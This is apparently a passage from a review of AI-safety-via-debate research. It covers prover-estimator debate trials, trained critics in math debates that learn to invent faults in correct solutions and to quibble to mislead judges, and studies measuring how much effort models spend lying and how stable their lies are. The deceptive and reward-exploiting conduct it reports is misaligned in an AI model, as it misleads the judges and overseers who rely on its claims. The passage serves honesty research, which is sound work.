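Prover-estimator debate doesn't ask a critic to find the flaw, so it might avoid spurious critiques. Guan and Hou tried it on reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with larger models judging the final claims.

They trained the estimator in every round, penalizing it by (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its stated probability that a claim is true and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. They trained the prover only every fifth round, so that the estimator could adapt to it, as the theory recommends. The models still did not learn to reason truthfully, and either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

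Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the game rewards at equilibrium and what models can learn through step-by-step training, and argue that the models' small size isn't the whole explanation. They may be right, but their experiment is too limited to establish this. Both players started from a model with only about a billion parameters, and training lasted at most 100 rounds. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The theory also requires a prover that can build stable arguments, which such a small model may be unable to do. The experiment shows that training on the game doesn't automatically produce the result the theory guarantees, but a capable model might still learn the honest strategy.

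### Why one role becomes more accurate and the other less honest

In both the July runs and Google DeepMind's, answers improved while objections became less honest. A single reward rule can produce both changes. Suppose the judge accepts solutions at the following made-up rates, and the critic's reward is the chance that the judge rejects the solution.

| Solution | What the critic does | Judge accepts | Critic's reward |
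|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Confirms it | 90% | 0.10 |
| Correct | Invents a fault | 60% | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Confirms it | 70% | 0.30 |
| Wrong | Shows the real fault | 15% | 0.85 |

To win, a critic should point out the real fault in a wrong solution and invent one in a correct solution. Against this critic, the solver earns 0.60 for a correct solution and 0.15 for a wrong one. This difference of 0.45 gives the solver a stronger incentive to be correct than the difference of 0.20 it would face if the critic confirmed every solution, so a critic that often lies can still make the solver more accurate. An honest critic would be better, with a difference of 0.75.

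The solver can win honestly, but the critic has to oppose even correct solutions, which become more common as training improves the solver. If the solver is right three times out of four, in three quarters of debates the critic can gain only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues' critic conceded often at first and rarely later, as one would expect from this incentive.

The two changes stay compatible only while the critic persuades the judge better with real faults than with invented ones. If harsh language made the judge accept 15% of all solutions, right or wrong, the solver would earn the same reward either way and learn nothing about mathematics. The word limit probably helped by preventing this.

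A critic can also object without lying. In the Google DeepMind experiment, one prompt told a critic that found no error to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. After training, the critic quibbled instead, presumably because an alleged error loses the solver more votes than a request to look closely. In the researchers' early experiments, letting debates end in a draw did no better than having no critic, even though it might seem to remove the pressure to allege errors.

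In both sets of runs, the same weights played solver and critic. Developers could drop the critic after training and use only the solver's answers, but the model giving those answers would still have learned to be accurate or to mislead, depending on which wins. Neither team tested which it would do in ordinary conversation.

### What accuracy in mathematics can show

Higher accuracy is weak evidence of honesty because a model can become more accurate by getting better at mathematics. At the start of training, Kenton and colleagues' solver got slightly fewer problems right than the judge model did on its own (66.7% on problems outside the training set), but it soon overtook the judge. The solver may have been as honest at the start, when it made more mistakes, as it was later.

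The researchers also scored only the final answer, so a solution could count as correct even if the reasoning was wrong or the model had misrepresented how it got there. The main measure in the July runs was also whether the solution was correct.

In mathematics, a model that reports honestly and one that says whatever the judge will accept will also mostly give the same answers. A judge that can solve two thirds of the problems without help will often notice a wrong answer, so the second model has to be right most of the time. On questions about history or politics, which can't be checked by calculation, the two models' answers may differ much more often. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to recognize persuasive or flattering arguments on such questions.

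None of the experiments with trained debaters tested honesty directly. To do so, researchers would have to ask a debater in a neutral setting what it believes and compare its answer with what it told the judge, much as the MASK benchmark does. Carro and colleagues (2025) measured their debaters' beliefs first, but those debaters had no training in debate.

### Measuring the effort and stability of lies

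Outside debate, researchers have measured the effort of lying more directly. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens three models used to reason before answering 210 multiple-choice questions. The models had to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who doesn't care whether an answer is true.

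All three models reasoned least when they were telling the truth. This fits the claim that lying takes more effort, since a liar has to work out the right answer and then choose a wrong one. But the models also reasoned more in the indifferent role than when telling the truth. The researchers had expected that role to need the least reasoning, because a model could pick any answer without finding out which was right. Some of the extra reasoning in lying may therefore come from playing an unusual role rather than from lying itself.

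Lying could also get easier with practice. These models were told to lie but not trained to, whereas debate training would reward a model over thousands of debates for lying well. Each lie was also a single letter that nobody questioned, so the experiment measured how hard it is to choose a lie rather than to defend one, which is what the argument for debate is mostly about.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) comes closer to measuring consistency. It gave models realistic moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside that the researchers could vary. Models were more likely to choose honesty when they reasoned first, and more likely still when they reasoned for longer. Deceptive answers were also less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, generating the answer again, or adding random noise to the model's activations turned deceptive answers into honest ones more often than the reverse.

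This result is encouraging for cross-examination, which depends on a liar's copies contradicting each other. If deceptive answers change more easily than honest ones, questioning ten copies of a debater should turn up contradictions more often when it is lying. But the models in this study chose whether to deceive and had not been trained to prefer deception. A debater rewarded in training for a particular lie might repeat it as reliably as the truth. The training experiments could have tested this by saving copies of the critic and asking each one about the fault it had alleged, but none of them used cross-examination.
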